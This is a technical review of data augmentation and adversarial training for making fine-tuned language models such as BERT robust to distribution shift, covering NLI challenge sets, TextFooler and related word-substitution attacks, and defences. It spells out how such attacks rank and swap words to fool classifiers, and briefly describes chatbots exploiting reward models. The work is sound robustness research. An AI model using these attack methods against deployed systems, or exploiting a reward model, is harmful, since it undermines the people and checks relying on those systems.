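# Data augmentation for making fine-tuned language models robust to distribution shift

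## What does it mean for a fine-tuned language model to be robust?

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of unlabelled text, for instance by predicting words blanked out of a sentence. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on examples of a single task labelled with the correct answers, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. BERT, which Google released in 2018, made this two-step method standard, and most of the controlled experiments on making fine-tuned models more robust used BERT or a close relative.

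Researchers usually grade a fine-tuned model on a part of the labelled dataset that they kept out of training. That part shares its origin with the training examples (same annotators, same sources, same habits of phrasing), so the result is an in-distribution accuracy. Examples from somewhere else yield an out-of-distribution accuracy, which is often much lower. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, write it as

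φ(θ) = E[ 1{f(x; θ) = y} ], with (x, y) drawn from P_OOD ≠ P_train

θ stands for the model's parameters, f(x; θ) for the label it predicts on input x, and y for the correct label. The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so φ is the expected share of correct predictions on the new distribution. A model is robust, in their usage, if its performance does not drop substantially under the shift. Ordinary supervised training does not guarantee this, since it only minimises errors on examples from P_train.

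People can disagree about what counts as "substantially" and about which distribution to use as P_OOD. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) uses the term more broadly to cover factuality, safety and fairness, under anything from typing errors to malicious prompts. For a model that sorts sentences into two or three classes, it is enough to define robustness as staying accurate under a distribution shift. Even this narrower definition has to specify the shift, because training that makes a model robust to one change in its inputs may not help with another.

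Data augmentation tries to narrow the gap by adding altered copies of training examples, or newly made examples, to the fine-tuning set.

### The task behind most of the experiments

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which the model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label).

Two datasets supply most of the training pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the first, SNLI, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, a sentence about puppies chasing a stick is neutral, and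 a sentence about the pets sitting on a couch is a contradiction. The method produced 570,000 pairs, nearly all built on photo captions.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected the 433,000 pairs in MNLI in much the same way, but took their premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

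### Three kinds of shift

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought together adversarial attacks, dataset biases and changes of domain, which researchers had mostly studied separately. In all three, the model receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it learned from. They differ in where the change comes from, so their scores need to be interpreted differently.

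**Perturbations chosen by an attacker.** The attacker takes an example that the model classifies correctly and searches for a small edit, such as a typo or a synonym, that changes the model's prediction but not the answer a human reader would give. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. A lower rate means the model is more robust to that attack. Because the search runs against one particular model, there is no fixed test set. Two success rates are comparable only if the attack and its limits were the same.

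In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write examples to fool a model. Each worker saw a passage and a target label and wrote hypotheses until one fooled the current model or the tries ran out. Other workers then checked the label. This went on for three rounds, each against a stronger model. After fine-tuning on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT, scored 90.8% on MNLI but 31.1% on Adversarial NLI, where random guessing gets 33%. The score is low partly because the test set holds only examples that had already fooled a model, and in the second and third rounds that model was itself a RoBERTa. On the first-round examples, which workers had aimed at BERT, RoBERTa reached 47.6%. Workers also wrote new hypotheses rather than making small edits to existing ones, and the premises are multi-sentence passages much longer than SNLI's captions,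 so the benchmark combines an attack with a change of domain.

**Challenge sets aimed at a spurious correlation.** A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training set but not in the task as people understand it. To build a challenge set, researchers choose a feature they suspect models rely on and write examples where it gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests for reliance on word overlap. A model might predict that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same for "The actor was paid by the judge". The paper's test set, HANS, also covers two narrower versions of the rule. One predicts entailment when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the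 premise, but "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". The other predicts entailment when the hypothesis is a complete clause from the premise, but "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, half of them entailments.

BERT fine-tuned on MNLI classified 84% of the MNLI test set correctly. On HANS, it classified 95% to 99% of the entailed pairs correctly, depending on the rule, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailed pairs for the three rules. It labeled most pairs "entailment" whether or not they were entailed. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%).

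MNLI's own test set could hardly have exposed the problem. Among the 392,702 MNLI training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that fit the overlap rule and 261 that break it. If the test set has similar proportions, a model that gets every rule-breaking pair wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

Small fine-tuned models still behave this way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training scores 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, but only 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, with a spread about as large as that last score. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model, both from much newer families, score 39.2% and 45.1% on non-entailed HANS pairs after fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI. These scores are better than BERT's but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.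 A model that always answers "entailment" would score about 50% on HANS overall, so the score on non-entailed pairs is more informative.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests for the same weakness in paraphrase detection. Its sentence pairs share nearly all their words but may or may not mean the same thing, like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The usual training set, pairs of questions from Quora, has only about 1,000 pairs that use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. BERT fine-tuned on the Quora pairs scored over 90% on Quora but 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Since 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have done about as well.

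Contrast sets can test a model without assuming which shortcut it has learned. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit existing test examples just enough to change the right answer, for instance by making a negative film review positive while keeping most of its wording. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original IMDb reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. Gardner and colleagues caution that such tests can show that a model has the wrong rule but cannot confirm that it has the right one, a limit that applies equally to HANS and PAWS.

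**Natural changes of domain or source** occur when the test text comes from a different place than the training text, without anyone designing it to be difficult. A common test is to fine-tune a model on film reviews and run it on reviews from Yelp, which *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) uses for restaurant reviews. The film reviews often come from SST-2, a set of short extracts by professional critics.

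The accuracy a model loses on data from a new source is hard to predict. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a strong network from before BERT, on MNLI. It scored 72.3% on the genres it was trained on (matched) and 72.1% on five unseen genres (mismatched). On SNLI's photo captions it scored 60.7%, while the same network trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. The drop may have been smaller on the unseen genres because their premises were new but the same people wrote the hypotheses.

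Kannangara and Dutta give recent figures for two small models under several distribution shifts. The models are distilled, meaning they learned partly from the correct labels and partly by imitating a larger model.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI (training source) | SNLI | HANS | SST-2 (training source) | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, extra small | 82.0 | 78.3 | 52.3 | 92.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 81.9 | 78.3 | 51.7 | 93.5 | 84.7 |

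When trained on MNLI, both models lose about four points on SNLI and about thirty on HANS. On Yelp, DeBERTa loses just over one point and Qwen almost nine, though Qwen's Yelp score varies by about three points between runs. A user would learn very little from an average over all these columns.

A method that improves one kind of robustness may not improve another. Li and colleagues cite methods that improve accuracy under one kind of shift but reduce it under another. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found that the method that most improved generalization was not among those that best resisted attacks.

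### What augmentation adds to the training objective

Plain fine-tuning looks for parameters θ that make the total loss on the n original examples small. Augmentation adds a second sum, over m altered or new examples:

L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + λ Σⱼ ℓ(x′ⱼ, y′ⱼ; θ)

The loss ℓ on one example is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The weight λ sets how much the additions count. With λ = 1 they count as ordinary training examples, and λ = 2 is equivalent to including each one twice. Some methods make the additions once, before training. Others generate new ones as the model changes, or perturb numbers inside the network. The second sum then works as a regulariser, an extra penalty that steers training. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) sorts adversarial training along roughly these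 lines. The second term can also do without labels by using a consistency loss, which penalises the model for giving different predictions on two versions of the same example.

Whether augmentation teaches a model to ignore a change or respond to it depends on y′, the label of the altered example. Suppose the original is "The film was superb", labeled positive. Changing "film" to "movie" keeps the label positive, so y′ = y. This is label-preserving augmentation, and it teaches the model to ignore the change. If we instead change "superb" to "dull", the label becomes negative, so y′ ≠ y, and this label-changing augmentation teaches the model to respond. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets because an attacker tries to change the model's answer without changing the correct one, while the maker of a contrast set changes the correct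 answer.

The choice of edits limits what a model can learn. Harmless reorderings can't teach it that word order matters, however many it sees, because a model that ignores word order gets all of them right. Label-changing edits carry the opposite risk, that the model learns to treat any edit of a kind it saw in training as reversing the label. And if an edit meant to be harmless changes the meaning, the training objective rewards a wrong prediction. Kannangara and Dutta used a language model to reword their training examples and discarded any rewording that would change the label.

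### An invented example

In an invented example, a training set contains 1,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 950 are entailments, so the rule "overlap means entailment" is 95% accurate on them. Someone then adds 400 overlapping pairs that are not entailments, all of the form "The actor was thanked by the judge" (premise) and "The actor thanked the judge" (hypothesis). The rule is now right on 950 of 1,400 pairs, or 68%.

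A model that uses only overlap minimizes its cross-entropy loss by predicting the observed frequency of entailment as its probability. When that frequency falls from 95% to 68%, the model's average loss on these pairs rises from 0.20 to 0.63 (in natural-log units), close to the 0.69 of a coin flip. Using other features could reduce the loss only slightly before the addition, and can now reduce it by about three times as much.

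The weight λ also changes this balance. At λ = 2.25, the 400 added examples count as 900, so entailment and non-entailment have 950 each and overlap doesn't predict the label. At λ = 5, they count as 2,000, and overlap becomes a 68% accurate sign of non-entailment, which is a new shortcut in the opposite direction.

This doesn't determine what the model will use instead of overlap. All 400 added pairs have a passive premise. Suppose only 40 of the original 1,000 pairs do, and 38 of those are entailments. Then the rule "overlap means entailment, unless the premise is passive" is right on 1,314 of the 1,400 pairs, or 94%. It fits the enlarged training set almost as well as the old shortcut fitted the original set, but it fails on every passive sentence whose active form does follow.

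Something close to this happens in real data. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that break the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a rule about negation to handle those pairs and still rely on overlap everywhere else. McCoy and colleagues also saw a version of this with passives. When they added HANS-like pairs to MNLI but left out the entailed passives, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right.

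They doubt, though, that BERT lacks the grammar. The same pre-trained model does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object, and they think fine-tuning on MNLI is unlikely to have erased that ability. They think MNLI training did too little to make the model apply it to inference. If that is right, the added examples only have to make syntax a better predictor than the competing shortcuts, rather than teach it from scratch.

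## Does training on word-substitution attacks protect a model?

A word-substitution attack finds a model's errors by automatic search, whereas building a challenge set like HANS requires someone to suspect a shortcut first. A defender can add the altered texts to the training set with their old labels. This is label-preserving augmentation in which every x′ is an example that the attacked model got wrong. It should help if the old label still fits the altered text and if later attackers work in a similar way, but there are reasons to doubt both conditions.

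### How an attack finds its words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that many later studies reuse. TextFooler can submit texts to the model and read its confidence scores, but not its parameters.

TextFooler first works out which words matter. It deletes each word wᵢ of a text X in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct label Y falls:

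I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ)

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the rise in the new label's score counts too. Suppose a model is 97% sure that "The film was superb" is positive. If it is 60% sure without "superb" and 96% sure without "film", then "superb" scores 0.37 and "film" scores 0.01, so the attack starts with "superb". The attack leaves function words such as "the" and "when" unchanged.

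For the top-ranked word, TextFooler looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors tuned to put synonyms close together. It drops candidates with a different part of speech and tries each of the others in the sentence. It then uses a separate network to turn the sentences into vectors, and drops any candidate that moves the sentence's vector too far from the original. If any remaining candidates change the model's prediction, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

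BERT changed its answer on one SNLI pair when "The child is at the beach" became "The youngster is at the shore". Under attack, its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI. On IMDb film reviews it fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, although the attack replaced only 6.1% of the words. Much of the drop comes from the ranking step, which chooses the words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of SNLI words as the attack did, but picked them at random, BERT still got 59.2% right.

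Other attacks follow the same outline but differ in details such as where they get replacement words. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations. BERT-Attack and BAE generate replacements with a masked language model, a network trained to fill gaps in sentences. These replacements read fluently but can reverse a sentence's meaning, since "superb" and "dull" fit the same gap.

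The search takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. In a text of m words with n substitutes each, every word has n + 1 options, including leaving it unchanged, so there are (n+1)^m combinations. Ten words with five substitutes each give 60 million. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, put the average at 6.5^4, or about 1,800, for an SNLI hypothesis and at 6^108, a number with 85 digits, for an IMDb review. TextFooler searches word by word and tries only a tiny fraction of these combinations, using about 60 queries to BERT per SNLI pair and 1,134 per IMDb review. That is easily manageable for an attacker altering one review, but a defender who wants to attack all 25,000 IMDb training reviews needs about 28 million queries.

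### A set made once, or fresh examples each epoch

The simplest defence is to run the attack once on the training set, add the examples that fooled the model and train again. When Jin and colleagues did this with BERT, accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR, a set of single-sentence film reviews, and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. According to *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), earlier word-level defences had to use a limited number of examples generated in advance because attacks were slow.

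Too few examples may not be the only problem. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, fine-tuned BERT on IMDb, attacked it with TextFooler and saved the altered reviews. The model classified 3.5% of the test reviews correctly under attack. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The second model, which had no defence either, classified 76.6% of the saved reviews correctly but only 1.6% when it was attacked afresh, so the saved reviews had depended on quirks of the first training run.

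Testing on saved attack examples can make a useless defence look excellent, and training on them may mostly fix weaknesses that the model no longer has. Generating new examples as the model changes could address both problems.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, built such a loop, called A2T. They train for one epoch (one pass over the data) on the original examples. Before each of three further epochs, they attack the current model until they have new examples equal to 20% of the training set. Attacking a larger share did not make the model more robust. To reduce computation, A2T ranks words by the gradient of the loss, which takes one forward and one backward pass instead of one query per word, and checks similarity with a smaller network. Attacking 1,000 IMDb reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

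The table gives the attack success rate against BERT before and after this training, with every attack run afresh against each model.

| Attack success rate (%), ordinary → A2T training | IMDb | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (the attack used in training) | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
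| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |

Yoo and Qi stress that the training helps against attacks it did not include, and in most of their comparisons it does. But outside IMDb the gains against those other attacks are small, even though TextFooler uses the same kind of synonym vectors as A2T. A2T is also a weaker attack because it works under strict similarity limits. Their results again show that accuracy on saved adversarial examples can overstate robustness. The A2T-trained model correctly classified 94% of the IMDb reviews with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT, yet a fresh TextFooler attack on it succeeded 66% of the time.

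When models were tested on text from another source, such as Yelp reviews after training on IMDb, training on the attacks raised accuracy in six of eight cases, by at most 0.9 points. BERT trained on MR lost 2.2 points on Yelp. On this evidence, there is little reason to train on the attacks if the concern is a change of domain rather than an attacker.

### Filling the space between examples

Si and colleagues took another route to the problem of coverage. If nobody can generate enough altered texts, perhaps the model can train on points in between the ones at hand. Their method, adversarial and mixup data augmentation (AMDA), first adds ordinary attack examples to the training set. It then draws random pairs from the enlarged set and blends them:

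x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Words can't be averaged directly, so x here stands for the numbers the network computes for a text at one of its upper layers. The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a blend of a positive and a negative review gets the label "70% positive, 30% negative", and the loss penalises the model for predicting other probabilities. A pair can be two original texts, two attacked texts or one of each. One variant (SMix) blends a single vector that represents the whole text, and the other (TMix) blends the vectors of all its tokens.

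| Accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Attack examples only | AMDA, SMix | AMDA, TMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| BERT, IMDb | 1.6 | 3.1 | 17.4 | 4.5 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 6.4 | 12.5 | 49.2 | 51.8 |
| RoBERTa, AG News (four news topics) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 56.3 |

AMDA beats attack examples alone in every row, and accuracy on unaltered text stays within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. The jump to 51.8%, which Si and colleagues highlight, is the exception, since on SST-2 and for BERT on IMDb the attack still breaks more than four answers in five. The IMDb figures come from only 488 reviews because attacking the full test set was too slow. On those reviews, blending alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack from 6.4% to 21.1% or 22.3%, more than attack examples alone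 did, but it made almost no difference for BERT.

Si and colleagues also count how many words an attack has to replace. PWWS replaced 37% of the words in IMDb reviews when attacking ordinary RoBERTa and 60% when attacking the AMDA-trained version. They take the higher figure as a sign of robustness. That is reasonable up to a point, but a review with 60% of its words replaced is probably no longer the same review.

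### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that most word substitutions made by these attacks do not preserve meaning. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT models fine-tuned on AG News and on short Yelp reviews. For each attack, they showed crowdworkers 100 single-word replacements, each in a window of 11 words, and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. Five workers rated each replacement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of TextFooler's replacements, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

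An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every replacement is. If p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words and q the share of acceptable replacements, then

share of valid attacks ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

With q = 0.24, a one-word attack has a 24% chance of being valid, a two-word attack about 6% and a three-word attack about 1%. Averaged over the real attacks, these chances imply that about 4% of TextFooler's attacks and 1% of BAE's are valid. The headline figure that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from this calculation.

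That figure comes from a formula that treats the replacements in a text as independent, not from people's judgments of whole attacks. Hauser and colleagues admit that the replacements aren't independent but think the estimate is, if anything, too generous, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The error could also go the other way. Suppose half of all texts allow good synonyms 48% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 24%, but 12% of two-word attacks are valid instead of 6%.

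Jin and colleagues had reported much more favorable ratings. Their judges gave the original and the altered text the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. Hauser and colleagues suspect that readers of two long, nearly identical texts skip over the details. The two teams also asked different questions, and the label is what matters for augmentation. In one review, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances", which loses much of the criticism, but most readers would probably still call the review negative. Single words matter more in NLI. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid running. If "kid" in the hypothesis becomes "girl", an entailment becomes neutral, and copying the old label trains the model on an error.

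Hauser and colleagues' own augmentation is informative because it should be noisier than any attack. For every training batch, they pick the 40% of words with the largest gradients, excluding function words. They replace each chosen word with a random word whose vector has a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original's, favoring less similar words. They then add the altered texts to the batch with their original labels. The method is fast because it requires no search.

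| BERT training | AG News: hours | AG News: TextFooler success | Yelp: hours | Yelp: TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 85.0% | 0.5 | 90.5% |
| Random replacements | 5.6 | 52.4% | 9.1 | 29.8% |
| Attack examples, made once | 45.2 | 56.2% | 56.9 | 95.1% |
| Attack examples, made during training | 160.3 | 34.5% | 107.9 | 59.5% |

Random replacement works better than the fixed set on both datasets, and takes about an eighth of the time on AG News and a sixth on Yelp. It does worse than fresh attack examples on AG News but better on Yelp, where Hauser and colleagues could not finish training on fresh examples because it took too much compute. The wrong labels seem to do little harm for topics and sentiment. A football report full of bad synonyms is still about sport, for example, and accuracy on unaltered text barely changed (94.6% to 94.8% on AG News, 97.3% to 97.1%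 on Yelp).

They did not test NLI, but Yoo and Qi did, and their results give the worry more support. When they trained BERT on SNLI with replacements from a masked language model, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI and from 73.3% to 70.9% on MNLI. Replacements from synonym vectors left both scores within half a point of ordinary training. Yoo and Qi think the masked model's replacements too often changed the meaning.

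Hauser and colleagues add a second step at test time, in which the system makes eight randomly altered copies of each input and adds up the model's scores for them. This brings every attack's success rate below 5%, but that figure overstates the protection because the attacks were run against the model without this step. They acknowledge that an attack on the whole system remains untested.

Their last experiment puts stricter limits on the attack. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so the text can drift further from the original with each substitution. Comparing each version with the original instead cut the attack's success rate against ordinary BERT to 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp. With stricter similarity thresholds as well, it fell to 7.5% and 11.1%. Much of the weakness that adversarial training is meant to fix may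 therefore come from altered texts that shouldn't count as successful attacks.

### A benchmark of checked attacks

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a test set meant to keep only altered texts that people still read correctly. Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection that includes SST-2 and MNLI. About half of the 4,978 test examples have altered words, many of them typos such as "fo01ish". A third have changes to whole sentences, such as rearranged syntax or an irrelevant web address at the end, and the rest come from sets that people wrote by hand.

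Wang and colleagues report that about 90% of the machine-made examples were invalid or ambiguous, but their breakdown suggests a smaller problem. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool all three target models or changed more than 15% of the words, and neither makes an example invalid. Five crowdworkers then labeled each remaining example. Fewer than four workers agreed on 30% to 40% of these, and the majority gave a different label from the original on another 20% to 30%. So more than half of the examples that people checked failed, even after the filters had removed the most heavily edited ones. This supports the direction of Hauser and colleagues' objection, but not its size.

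In 2021, models did badly on the remaining examples. ELECTRA-large, a successor to BERT, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa-large, the best of those tested, fell from 92.67 to 60.86. Some drop was inevitable because the examples were chosen to fool BERT and RoBERTa models, but ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa.

Current language models mostly answer such questions from a prompt, without fine-tuning on GLUE. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, August 2026) tested more than 120 of them. Its adversarial robustness score combines AdvGLUE with AdvGLUE++, a later set that uses TextFooler and two similar attacks, according to *Decomposed Trust* (2025). Two models with the same base architecture scored 56.9 and 2.6 out of 100. Deniz and colleagues attribute the lower score to distillation that trained the weaker model on another model's outputs without correcting its own.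 Random guessing would score far above 2.6, so that model probably failed to give usable answers rather than being misled by synonyms. The better models of 2021 scored close to 56.9 on a somewhat different test.

### What a model forgets while it trains on attacks

Even with correct labels, training on attacks can damage a pre-trained model. Dong and colleagues measured how far the parameters of BERT-class models move from their pre-trained values during fine-tuning. In adversarial fine-tuning, the distance kept growing as training went on, and it grew more when they gave robustness more weight. They attribute this partly to the altered texts, which look unlike the pre-training text, so fitting them moves the model away from its starting point. The other reason they give is that adversarial fine-tuning needs several times as many steps. They argue that the model loses general knowledge of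 language that would have helped it resist the attack. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on something new.

They start from a loss with two parts:

−log q(y|x) + β · KL( q(·|x) ‖ q(·|x̂) )

The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy on the original text x. The second is a consistency loss, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change between x and its worst permitted alteration x̂. Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT) adds a third part, which uses a frozen copy of the pre-trained model to process the original texts. This part trains the fine-tuned model so that its internal features for an altered text can be used to pick out the frozen copy's features for the matching original from those of other texts with the same label. That is possible only if the fine-tuned model keeps much of the information that the frozen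 copy extracts. Comparing only texts with the same label avoids a conflict with the main task of pushing the classes apart.

Under a genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts, ordinary BERT scored 38.1% on IMDb. Adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 74.8% and RIFT to 77.2%. For RoBERTa, the figures were 42.1%, 70.3% and 73.5%. Across both models, two datasets and two attacks, RIFT scored 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than adversarial fine-tuning. Simply penalising distance from the pre-trained parameters helped in some cases and hurt in others. Forgetting seems to occur, but preventing it adds much less than adversarial training itself.

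A larger drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered text. BERT with RIFT classified 78.3% of unaltered IMDb reviews correctly, hardly more than its 77.2% under attack, while Jin and colleagues' ordinary BERT got 90.9% of unaltered reviews right. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is only rough, but the gap of about 12 points suggests that this model gained its stability by giving up a lot of accuracy on unaltered reviews.

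Newer models remain vulnerable to word-substitution attacks. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned ten models, from BERT to the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2B, to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. The attacks TextFooler and A2T together succeeded on 44% to 49% of attempts against BERT, depending on the dataset, and on 43% to 68% against Gemma. Fine-tuning on a related dataset first often raised accuracy, but it also raised the attack success rate in most training sequences for eight of the ten models. When they trained BERT on the three datasets in a row with 10% adversarial examples, A2T's final success rate fell from 33.1% to 26.4% on gender bias, the last dataset, but rose from 21.6% to 25.3% on hate speech, the first.

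### Does protection against swapped words extend to inserted text?

Attackers can change a text in ways other than replacing words. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one kind of change protects against another. They studied three kinds of models that score text. Retrievers and rerankers sort passages by relevance to a search query, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers. The scores make it easy to tell when an attack has worked, because an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected answer outscores the chosen one.

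The swapping attacks edit a bad text in up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates at each step. One uses gradients to propose new tokens (HotFlip), one uses a masked language model, and one makes crude edits such as deleting or doubling words. Some insertion attacks add an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeed if the text's score goes up. Others paste the search query into an irrelevant passage and succeed if that passage ranks first. For most of the training methods, Tamber and colleagues add a penalty whenever an altered text x′ outscores its original x, proportional to max(0, s(x′) − s(x))², where s is the score.

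The pattern is clearest for the reranker, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Almost every swapping attack eventually succeeds with so many steps, so the average number of edits (in brackets) is more informative than the success rate.

| Reranker trained against | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.08% |
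| HotFlip swaps | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Inserted text | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Combination | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on HotFlip's word swaps nearly tripled the work HotFlip needed to succeed, and increased the work needed by about a quarter when a masked language model chose the swaps. It didn't help against an inserted sentence. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with swaps. Reward models trained on inserted text did resist swaps better, with HotFlip needing 142 edits instead of 94, but a defender couldn't have predicted that improvement.

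The combined training uses crude edits, HotFlip swaps, inserted text and small perturbations of the word vectors. It protects almost as well as each specialised method against the attacks that method targets, and it also protects against the others. It had little effect on average task performance in ordinary use, which rose from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker and from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. None of these models is a classifier, so the numbers don't carry over directly to sentiment or NLI. But training on word substitutions probably fails to protect classifiers against other attacks too, since a consistency loss on synonyms doesn't train a model to handle irrelevant sentences.

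Training a chatbot to score well on a reward model can act like an attack on that model, even when nobody means harm, because the training will find bad answers that score highly if they exist. Tamber and colleagues trained one Llama-3.1-8B chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had received the combined training. A language model judge rated the second chatbot's answer better in 46.1% of comparisons and the first's in 39.9%, with the rest tied.

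## Does perturbing embeddings work better than changing words?

A word-substitution attack has to try words one by one because no text lies partway between "film" and "movie". A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding, which has 768 numbers in the standard BERT. These numbers can be changed by any amount, and everything the model computes after the lookup is a smooth function of them. One backward pass therefore gives the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each number moved slightly. Someone who can alter the embeddings directly can follow the gradient to increase the loss without searching through words.

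HotFlip and A2T use the same gradients, but only to estimate which word to swap. The swap then replaces that word's vector with the vector of another real word. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to a vector, so it may poorly predict the effect of a full swap.

### The objective and one step of the search

Let X be the embeddings of a text, y its label and δ a perturbation added to X. Adversarial training in embedding space looks for parameters θ that solve

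min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss at the worst perturbation no larger than ε, and training tries to minimize it. The limit ε replaces the synonym lists and similarity checks used in word attacks, on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the label correct.

No formula gives the worst δ exactly, so training approaches it by projected gradient steps:

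δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖ )

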